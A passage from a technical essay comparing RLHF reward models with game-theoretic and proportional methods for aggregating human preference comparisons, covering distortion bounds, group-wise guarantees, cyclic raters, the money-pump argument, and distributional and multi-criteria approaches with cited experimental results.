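|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

S is the best response by far. Q is better than R for the average user (0.194 against 0.03), and raters prefer Q to R 71% of the time. But suppose S appears hundreds of times as often as Q or R in the comparisons, so the rewards of Q and R depend almost entirely on their win rates against S. R wins 3.6% of those comparisons and Q wins 3.2%, so R gets the higher reward. The 3% of users who love R nearly always choose it over S. The other 97% find Q slightly less bad than R, but this has little effect on the win rates because both lose so heavily to S.

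If the reference policy gives Q and R about equally often and almost never gives S, a KL limit can prevent the policy from giving S but let it choose freely between Q and R. RLHF then gives R almost every time, and the average user gets about a sixth of the benefit Q would have provided. The game-theoretic method gives Q, since most raters prefer it to R. As β grows, the minority needed to put R ahead shrinks exponentially, so the loss under RLHF can grow exponentially. If developers don't draw the two responses in each pair independently, the loss has no upper limit.

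This failure depends on a large mismatch between the responses in the comparisons and those in the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the reference policy, though the lower bound of about β still applies.

### How much the worst case matters

The bounds assume that every user has the same β, that different people's utilities are on a common scale, and that the policy can be any distribution over responses to each prompt. They also measure the loss as a ratio, which can exaggerate small differences. In the example with L, when the second group's utility falls to 0.01, the ratio is close to its maximum, but the choice is between average utilities of 0.025 and 0.010, and almost all users get almost no utility either way.

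A method with a better worst case can still do worse for a particular population. The twenty raters choose exactly according to their rankings, which corresponds to an infinite β, so none of these bounds applies to them. If each rater gets a utility of 1 from their first choice, 0.5 from their second and 0 from their third, always giving A yields an average utility of 0.575. The equilibrium mixture yields 0.50, so the reward-based method serves the average user better.

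Suppose instead that the seven raters who rank C first get 1 from it and almost nothing from A or B, while everyone else gets 0.1 from their first choice and 0.05 from their second. The average is then 0.36 for C, 0.20 for the mixture and 0.04 for A. The comparisons are identical in both cases, so the mixture serves as a hedge. It lowers the average slightly in the first case and prevents a large loss in the second.

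### Guarantees for groups

A policy that is good for the average user can still be bad for a particular group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, obtain the same optimal bound for many groups at once by giving different users different policies. An assistant with user accounts can do this because it has access to each user's settings, custom instructions and saved memories.

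If the groups don't overlap, developers can solve a separate game for each. But a user can belong to several groups, and each user receives only one response. Treating every combination of groups separately would split the data into as many as 2^K parts for K groups. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one policy per group and serve each user a weighted average of the policies for the groups they belong to. After each comparison, the algorithm updates the policy and the weight of every group that includes the user. The final policy is an average over all rounds, as in self-play.

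Each group's benchmark is the best single policy for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. The guarantee improves when group members agree, and their distortion approaches 1 if they share a favourite response that the KL limit allows.

Brodkey and colleagues tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person, and evaluated six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. In the second test, a language model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen different personas. The table shows the average distortion of whichever group fared worst:

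| Policy | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group-based method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| NLHF, one policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained, options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, training one policy on everyone's preferences left the worst-served group worse off than picking at random would have. Both tests used a short list of fixed options, so neither involved training a language model. The researchers chose the coffee groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, which may have made the groups differ more than arbitrary ones would.

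### When a minority gets nothing

Developers often can't identify groups, so they have to serve everyone with one policy. Without a KL penalty, either method can then produce a policy that never gives the response a 49% minority prefers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each response a probability close to the share of raters who rank it first.

Pairwise comparisons put an upper limit on the share of raters who rank a response y first, though they don't reveal that share directly. A rater who ranks y first chooses it in every comparison, so the share can't exceed y's lowest win rate. Kim and colleagues make each response's probability proportional to this lowest win rate. For the twenty raters, the lowest rates are 40% for A (against C), 25% for B (against A) and 35% for C (against B). These add up to 100%, so the policy's probabilities exactly match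 the shares of raters who rank each response first.

The match is usually less exact because the lowest win rates tend to add up to more than 100%. If ten closely matched responses each had a lowest win rate of 45%, the total would be 450%, and a group might get less than a quarter of its proportional share. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee a group more than 2/M of that share, which is 2% for 100 responses.

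The rule also gives duplicated candidates too much probability. With three copies of C, each copy still has a lowest win rate of 35%, so together they get 62% of the probability instead of 35%. The rule also assumes that every rater has a ranking. It gives the same 40-25-35 policy for the alternative population described earlier, in which half the raters have cyclic preferences and no first choice.

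The main drawback is that the method doesn't always give the Condorcet winner. A method that did would give no probability to the responses other people rank first, so no rule can satisfy both requirements. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter that shifts probability toward the response whose lowest win rate against any other response is highest. At the parameter's extreme, the policy always gives that response, which is A for the twenty raters and is the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

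In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional policy beat a randomly chosen film in 60% of comparisons, against 78% for RLHF and 77% for NLHF. But it gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share, while the other two methods gave some films nothing. The results with a language model were less clear. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to name a colour, the least-favoured group got only 9% of its share, and the trained model's win rate against the untrained one was 62%, compared with 86% for DPO. On more realistic prompts, with judgements by GPT-4.1, the differences from DPO were small.

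Choosing responses at random in proportion to each group's size doesn't necessarily satisfy more people, because the choice doesn't depend on which group the user belongs to. With a 90–10 split, always giving the majority's preferred response satisfies 90% of users. Giving it 90% of the time and the minority's 10% of the time satisfies, on average, 81% from the majority and 1% from the minority, or 82% in total. The argument for proportionality is that every user has some chance of getting the response they want.

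### When a small shift in opinion changes the answer

A policy that depends on a narrow majority can change abruptly when a few people change their minds. The equilibrium changes gradually in the three-group population from Munos and colleagues, where each group cares about only one pair of responses. If one group shrinks from a third of the raters to 30% and the other two grow equally, the equilibrium moves only from equal thirds to 35%, 35% and 30%.

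The equilibrium is so stable here because the cycle can't break. The only people with an opinion on each pair agree with one another, so no change in the group sizes can reverse a majority. Among the twenty raters, a majority can reverse. Seven of them rank C over A over B, and if some of these swapped their top two choices, C's lead over A would shrink while the other two margins stayed the same. A's share of the equilibrium would be 0.15/(0.40 + m), where m is C's margin over A:

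| Raters who swap | Share preferring C to A | Equilibrium (A, B, C) | A's share with τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30, 20, 50 | 41 |
| 1 | 55% | 33, 11, 56 | 47 |
| 2 | 50% | Any mix of A and C with at least 37.5 A | 55 |
| 3 | 45% | 100, 0, 0 | 63 |

A's share rises gradually to 37.5% as C's lead disappears, then jumps to 100% once A leads by any amount, because A then beats both of the others. The unpenalised reward-based method gives A in all four cases, so it is more stable here. The KL penalty removes the jump, but a weaker penalty makes the change steeper. The last column assumes a reference policy that gives the three equally often. When opinion is close to a tie, sampling error alone can determine whether A's share is below or above the jump, so two equally good datasets could produce very different models.

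Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, studied this sensitivity in leaderboards, where the game chooses a mixture of whole language models. In one example, English speakers prefer model 1 to both others, while Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle in which model 3 beats model 1. All these majorities are 80%. If English speakers are just over half the population, model 1 gets all the probability. If they are just under half, models 1 and 3 split it equally.

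In real data from LMArena, votes differed greatly between groups defined by the language of the prompt. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two different language groups picked at random had opposite majorities 42% to 47% of the time. Applied to the pooled votes, the game-theoretic method selected a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did noticeably worse in some languages.

The proposed alternative, a robust lottery, maximises the lowest win rate across a range of possible group sizes. If the range includes every possible mix, the lottery maximises the win rate of the worst-served group. For LMArena, this lottery spread its probability over four models. It improved the worst group's win rate on votes held back for testing, with a modest loss for the best-served groups. The gap between win rates on the training and test votes fell from about 6% to 2%.

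The drawback of full robustness is that it ignores group sizes. For the twenty raters, the fully robust lottery gives each response a third of the time, and it would do so even if one group contained 19 of them. Its guarantee is also weak, because a rival that always gives A would win five comparisons in six among the raters who rank A first. Khalaf and colleagues let the user choose how far the group sizes may shift, and allowing only a small shift keeps the result closer to the ordinary equilibrium.

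### Training against uncertain preferences

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to policy training. The policy plays against an adversary that chooses both the rival policy and the preference matrix. The matrix must stay within a set distance of the estimated one, and reversing a 52% majority takes a much smaller change than reversing an 80% one.

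The first test used 60 artificial cycles, each with one narrow majority of 51.5% to 54% and two large ones. The ordinary equilibrium fell about 0.032 short of the best achievable worst-case score, on a scale where a win counts as 1. Robust training closed nearly all of this gap when it was set for the right amount of uncertainty, but it did worse than the ordinary equilibrium when it was set for much more uncertainty than there was.

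For a more realistic test, Ahmed and colleagues trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts and compared it with one trained with Nash-MD. Three AI judges not used in training each assessed two versions of the robust model. In five of the six comparisons, they preferred its summaries between 58% and 73% of the time, and the sixth was a statistical tie. The preference model used in training produced cycles in only 1.4% of triples, so cycles probably explain little of the improvement. Ahmed and colleagues say that none of their experiments verifies the theoretical guarantees, and the summarisation test used a modified algorithm that the proofs don't cover.

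## What each method decides about inconsistent raters

A rater whose preferences form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) has exactly the same effect on a Bradley-Terry reward as one who tosses a coin. The rater with cyclic preferences can shift the von Neumann winner slightly or change it completely. Neither method tracks which rater gave which answer, so developers who choose one also decide, usually without noticing, how much a self-contradicting rater's answers count. Distinguishing such raters from people who merely disagree with each other requires data that most preference datasets omit.

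### Adding five raters

Suppose five more people join the twenty who compared replies to the jobless user, and they answer at random. On average they split evenly on each pair, so every margin shrinks by a fifth. The rewards shrink too, but A still comes first, then C, then B. The unpenalised equilibrium doesn't change, because its weights depend only on the ratios between the margins.

In the next example, five people who all prefer A to B, B to C and C to A replace the coin-flippers. The last column of the table shows what happens with the opposite cycle, where they all prefer B to A, C to B and A to C.

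| | Original twenty | Plus five coin-flippers | Plus five cyclic raters | Plus five reverse-cyclic raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| B over C | 65% | 62% | 72% | 52% |
| C over A | 60% | 58% | 68% | 48% |
| Average win rates (A, B, C) | 57.5, 45, 47.5 | 56, 46, 48 | 56, 46, 48 | 56, 46, 48 |
| Highest reward | A | A | A | A |
| Equilibrium (A, B, C) | 30, 20, 50 | 30, 20, 50 | 31, 26, 43 | 100, 0, 0 |

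A cyclic rater gives each reply one win and one loss, and a rater who flips a coin does the same on average. The fitted rewards are therefore the same in all three enlarged populations, at about 0.16 for A, −0.05 for C and −0.11 for B. More comparisons from the same people would not make the rewards differ between populations.

The equilibrium counts cyclic answers as votes, even though the raters who give them have no favourite reply. Five raters who cycle in the same direction as the majority add an equal amount to each margin, which moves the mixture toward equal thirds. Five who cycle in the opposite direction subtract an equal amount from each margin, which is enough to reverse the narrowest majority. A then beats both of the others, so the model always gives A.

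Neither training method uses the sum of the three shares around the loop. In the first cyclic population, that sum is 2.2, which proves that at least a fifth of the raters are cyclic. In the second, it is 1.6, which consistent raters could also produce.

Raters who answer at random do more harm when there is a KL penalty. Shrinking every margin by a fifth has the same effect on the game as raising the penalty weight τ by a quarter, so these raters leave the policy closer to the reference policy. Under the reward-based method with τ = 0.1 and an even reference policy, A's share falls from 91% to 84%.

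Carelessness also matters more when it is concentrated in one group. Suppose the seven raters who rank C over A over B are tired and give the wrong answer on 20% of pairs, while everyone else is careful. Their wrong answers cancel some of their right ones, so the seven have as much influence as 4.2 careful raters. The equilibrium changes from 30% A, 20% B and 50% C to 51% A, 7% B and 42% C, and C drops from second place to last in the reward ranking. Both methods give less influence to people who answer erratically, even if they care as much about the result as anyone else.

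### Five built-in assumptions

An and Du suggest using the axioms of voting theory as a vocabulary for auditing learned systems. Five questions bring out most of what the two methods assume about raters:

| Question | Bradley-Terry reward | Preference game |
|---|---|---|
| Is a cycle an error or information? | An error: the fit drops the cyclic part | Information: the cycle determines the mixture |
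| Does self-contradiction differ from disagreement? | No: a cyclic rater counts as a coin-flipper | No: one person's three answers count like answers from three people |
| Does strength of feeling count? | Only through the sizes of majorities, added up over all pairs | Only through the sizes of majorities, and not at all if there is a Condorcet winner |
| Who settles ties? | The reference policy or, without a penalty, accidents of training | The reference policy or, without a penalty, the starting point of the algorithm |
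| What does the reference policy contribute? | Starting odds, and often the responses that raters compare, which can change the ranking | Starting odds; the choice of compared responses affects only how accurately the model learns each pair |

The comparison data partly determine how each method handles strength of preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if comparisons come from people with different utilities, no procedure that turns those comparisons into scores can always rank responses by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons. In their example, most users of a college admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the grant out, although the minority who need it lose far more than the others gain.

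Developers can change some of these assumptions. For example, they could keep the distinction between "slightly better" and "much better" that many rating forms already record, though raters may use such scales differently.

### The case for repairing a cyclic preference

Whether a cyclic rater's comparisons should count depends on whether cyclic preferences can be reasonable. The earlier rater, who picks the more useful reply when the difference in usefulness is large and the warmer one otherwise, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) report that most theorists consider such preferences irrational, and the standard argument for this view is the money pump.

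Suppose the rater has reply A, and a seller offers to replace it with C for one cent. He prefers C, so he pays. He then pays a cent to replace C with B, and another to replace B with A. He now has the reply he started with and is three cents poorer.

A rater who foresees all three offers can avoid this, as Gustafsson explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He knows that if he accepts B, he will go on to pay for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore mean giving up C for A at a further cost, and he prefers C to A. So he stops after one trade, having paid for a reply he preferred to his original one.

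Gustafsson's improved version catches even a rater who plans ahead. The rater again starts with A, and the seller makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as he accepts one:

1. Pay a cent and keep A.
2. Exchange A for B, free of charge.
3. Exchange A for C, free of charge.

He would accept the third offer if it came, because he prefers C to A. So at the second offer he would be choosing between B and C, and he would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A with one cent less. He prefers A to B by more than a cent, so he pays, although he could have kept A without paying by refusing every offer.

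This argument assumes that a rational person never knowingly pays for something they could keep for free, and that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, not on offers already refused. Gustafsson also assumes that if a set of preferences would force someone to be irrational in even one possible situation, it is irrational in every situation, so it doesn't matter that nobody is likely to run this scheme on a rater. The argument is therefore about ideal rationality, and Gustafsson does not claim that cyclic preferences usually do any harm.

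Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) list two further penalties, which are closer to a developer's problem. Preferences over pairs may not determine what to choose from the whole set, and whoever sets the order of the comparisons can control the result. If our rater compares A with B and then the winner with C, he ends up with C. If he starts with B and C, he ends up with A, and if he starts with C and A, he ends up with B. They also quote a 1957 observation that people who notice a cycle in their own answers are willing to admit the inconsistency and change their answers.

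All this is a good reason to ask the rater again, but it doesn't show which of his three answers should change. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to those answers doesn't show this either, because it gives all three replies the same score.

### The case for accepting it

Peter Fishburn, one of the inventors of maximal lotteries, thought it was a mistake to demand that preferences form a ranking. In *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory* (Fishburn, 1991), he contrasts researchers who blame cycles on sloppy choices or poor judgement with others who think careful comparison can produce cycles.

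Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, defend the second view. They point out that one person weighing up several attributes can run into the same paradox as a group of voters. Gambles provide a simple illustration. Suppose each of three gambles pays one of three equally likely prizes:

- X pays $2, $4 or $9.
- Y pays $1, $6 or $8.
- Z pays $3, $5 or $7.

X pays more than Y in five of the nine possible combinations, Y pays more than Z in five of nine, and Z pays more than X in five of nine. Someone who always takes the gamble more likely to pay more will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X without making any mistake. That rule may not be sensible, since all three gambles pay $5 on average.

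Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility theory describes such a person without forcing a ranking on them. Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026), in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, give a short modern statement of it. Instead of a utility u(x) for each option, the theory has a number φ(x, y) for each pair, which is positive when the person prefers x to y. As in the General Preference Model, swapping the options reverses the sign. To compare two lotteries, we average φ over independent draws from each. Ordinary expected utility is the special case

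φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y)

in much the same way that a Bradley-Terry reward is a special case of a preference model.

The minimax theorem then guarantees that some lottery is at least as good as every other by the rater's standards. If φ is 1 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, this lottery gives each reply a third of the time. If the rater feels three times as strongly about C over A as about the other two pairs, it gives A 20%, B 60% and C 20%. B's share rises because B isn't part of the strong preference. If the rater always gives the same three answers, comparisons alone can't show that one preference is stronger than the others.

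Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, use the same theory to justify the preference game for groups. Each rater contributes 1 when they prefer x to y and −1 when they prefer y to x, and the group's φ is the total. For A over B, the twenty raters give 15 − 5 = 10, which is proportional to the margin. They prove that, for broad enough sets of possible preferences and when the group doesn't have to produce a ranking, adding is the only way to combine raters' preferences that treats everyone equally and satisfies the conditions of Arrow's impossibility theorem. A cyclic rater's φ is as well defined as anyone else's, so on this view the five extra raters belong in the total.

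Giving up rankings can mean losing guarantees that hold under expected utility. Becker and colleagues study how to divide objects among people by lottery. With expected utility, there is always a division that wastes nothing and leaves nobody envying anyone else's lottery. They give an example with three people and three objects where no such division exists under SSB preferences.

### Whether a lottery settles anything

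Brandl and Brandt reply to the money pump argument that the seller offers only two or so options at a time and never lets the person choose from all possible lotteries. Given that choice, the person could take the unbeaten lottery and would have no reason to exchange it.

But the user receives only one reply drawn from the lottery. If it is A, our rater would still rather have C, and the seller can start again. If the user can only press a "regenerate" button, however, he has no reason to press it. A new draw from equal thirds is as likely to give him C, which he prefers to A, as B, which he likes less, and otherwise it gives him A again. The same is true if he first received B or C. It also holds on average for the twenty raters, because their 30-20-50 mixture wins exactly half of its comparisons with each reply. But if a menu showed the user all three replies, he would again prefer another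 reply to whichever one he had.

So the lottery mostly postpones the choice. This seems acceptable when the model has to answer and nobody can ask the rater anything more. If the cycle came from a mistake, it is better to ask the rater again. If it came from a conflict between warmth and usefulness, the model might do better to ask the user which they want.

### A range of scores for each response

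Other methods try to keep more of the information that one score per response discards. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues developed to deal with hidden context, gives each response a probability distribution over scores. In the simpler version this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the predicted chance that raters prefer y to y' is

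Φ((μ(y) − μ(y')) / √(σ(y)² + σ(y')²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the other version, the network divides the probability among a fixed list of score levels, and the response with the higher draw wins.

The version with normally distributed scores can't represent a majority cycle, because the response with the higher mean always gets the majority. The version with score levels can, and gambles X, Y and Z are an example if their prizes are read as scores. But any set of drawn scores puts the responses in order, so the predicted shares around a loop of three can't add up to more than 200%. This rules out the 80%, 72% and 68% produced by the five cyclic raters, which add up to 220%. The method in effect assumes that every judgement comes from some ranking, as does the model with several latent rankings that Chawla and colleagues fitted to language models' choices.

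Distributional preference learning is good at detecting that the data is missing information that affected the raters' choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues measure the share of the variation in scores that lies between responses rather than within them. On the HH-RLHF chatbot data, the version that uses normal distributions gave 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons. The share fell to 0.53 when they mixed the two sets without labels. Careless raters would also lower it, so a low value doesn't identify the cause.

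Developers can also use the distributions to avoid responses that divide raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution instead of the average:

| Reward model trained on the mixed data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal version, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal version, bottom 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
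| Score levels, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from the cautious scoring, since both versions did worse than an ordinary reward model when they used the average. Accuracy on helpfulness was about two points lower than with the ordinary model. Scoring by the bottom 1% nearly gives any sizeable group of objectors a veto. That makes sense for dangerous requests but is harder to defend for questions of tone, where it would favour replies that nobody objects to.

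### Separate criteria

*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from two causes of cycles. A judge may be inconsistent on a single criterion, or may combine several criteria into one verdict. Our rater does the second. He ranks A over B over C when asked only about warmth, and C over B over A when asked only about usefulness. His answers form a cycle only when he has to give one verdict for both.

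PROSPER asks an AI judge for a separate verdict on each item of a checklist written for the prompt. It looks for a policy that does as well as possible on its worst criterion, against an opponent chosen to exploit that weakness. The minimax theorem fails in this setting, so it matters which player moves first, and ordinary self-play loses its usual guarantee.

A penalty for moving away from the reference policy keeps the opponent in check. It also gives the best opponent a simple formula:

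π'(y') is proportional to π_ref(y') · e^(−P(π ≻ y')/β)

Here P(π ≻ y') is the trained policy's win rate against y' on the chosen criterion, and β is the strength of the penalty. The opponent is therefore the reference policy with extra weight on responses that the trained policy beats less often, and developers don't need to train a second model. In each round, PROSPER samples responses from both the current and the reference policy, finds the worst criterion for each prompt, and updates the policy by regression.

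Focusing on the worst criterion is itself a strong choice. Suppose the judge is certain of both of our rater's rankings and the reference policy gives the three replies equally often. The best policy then gives A half the time and C half the time, and never gives B. The opponent can always give the warmest reply and have the judge compare warmth, or give the most useful one and have the judge compare usefulness, and B loses both comparisons. Users who wanted a compromise would never see B, the only reply that mixes consolation with advice. A trivial checklist item could also have too much influence if the policy does badly on it.

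Zhang and colleagues tested for cycles on 100 prompts, using responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cycles became common as they compared more responses per prompt. Judging one item at a time made them less frequent but did not eliminate them. They then trained the same model with PROSPER and with a variant that asked the judge for a single overall verdict:

| Model | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
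|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.2 | 25.3 |
| Single overall verdict | 42.0 | 38.2 |
| Fixed opponent | 45.5 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 46.1 | 37.6 |

Separate criteria helped on one benchmark and made almost no difference on the other. These averages don't show whether PROSPER improved answers to the prompts where the judge's preferences were cyclic.

### The extra data needed

Distributional preference learning needs only the usual anonymous comparisons, so it can detect hidden context but not explain it. The robust lotteries of Khalaf and colleagues guard against uncertain margins but also don't explain where the uncertainty comes from. PROSPER needs a checklist for every prompt and a verdict on every item. Zhang and colleagues used an existing dataset of prompts with checklists written by a large language model and averaged five queries to the judge for each verdict. Using human raters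 instead would be much more expensive.

The easiest useful addition is probably an anonymous label for each rater. Twenty people judging all three pairs would make 60 judgements, the same number as asking a different group of twenty about each pair. With labels, developers could see whether the original preference matrix came from twenty people who each had a consistent ranking or from a group in which half had cyclic preferences.

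One round of labels isn't enough to tell a slip from a settled preference, so some raters would have to answer the same questions twice. A rater who has a ranking but slips on 20% of pairs has less than a 2% chance of giving the same cycle both times, and a rater who answers by coin flip has about a 3% chance. Someone who repeats a cycle therefore probably means it, unless they remember their earlier answers, so the second round should come some days later.

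A developer who found the five reverse-cyclic raters this way would still have to decide whether to count them. Leaving them out gives the 30-20-50 mixture, and counting them gives A every time.
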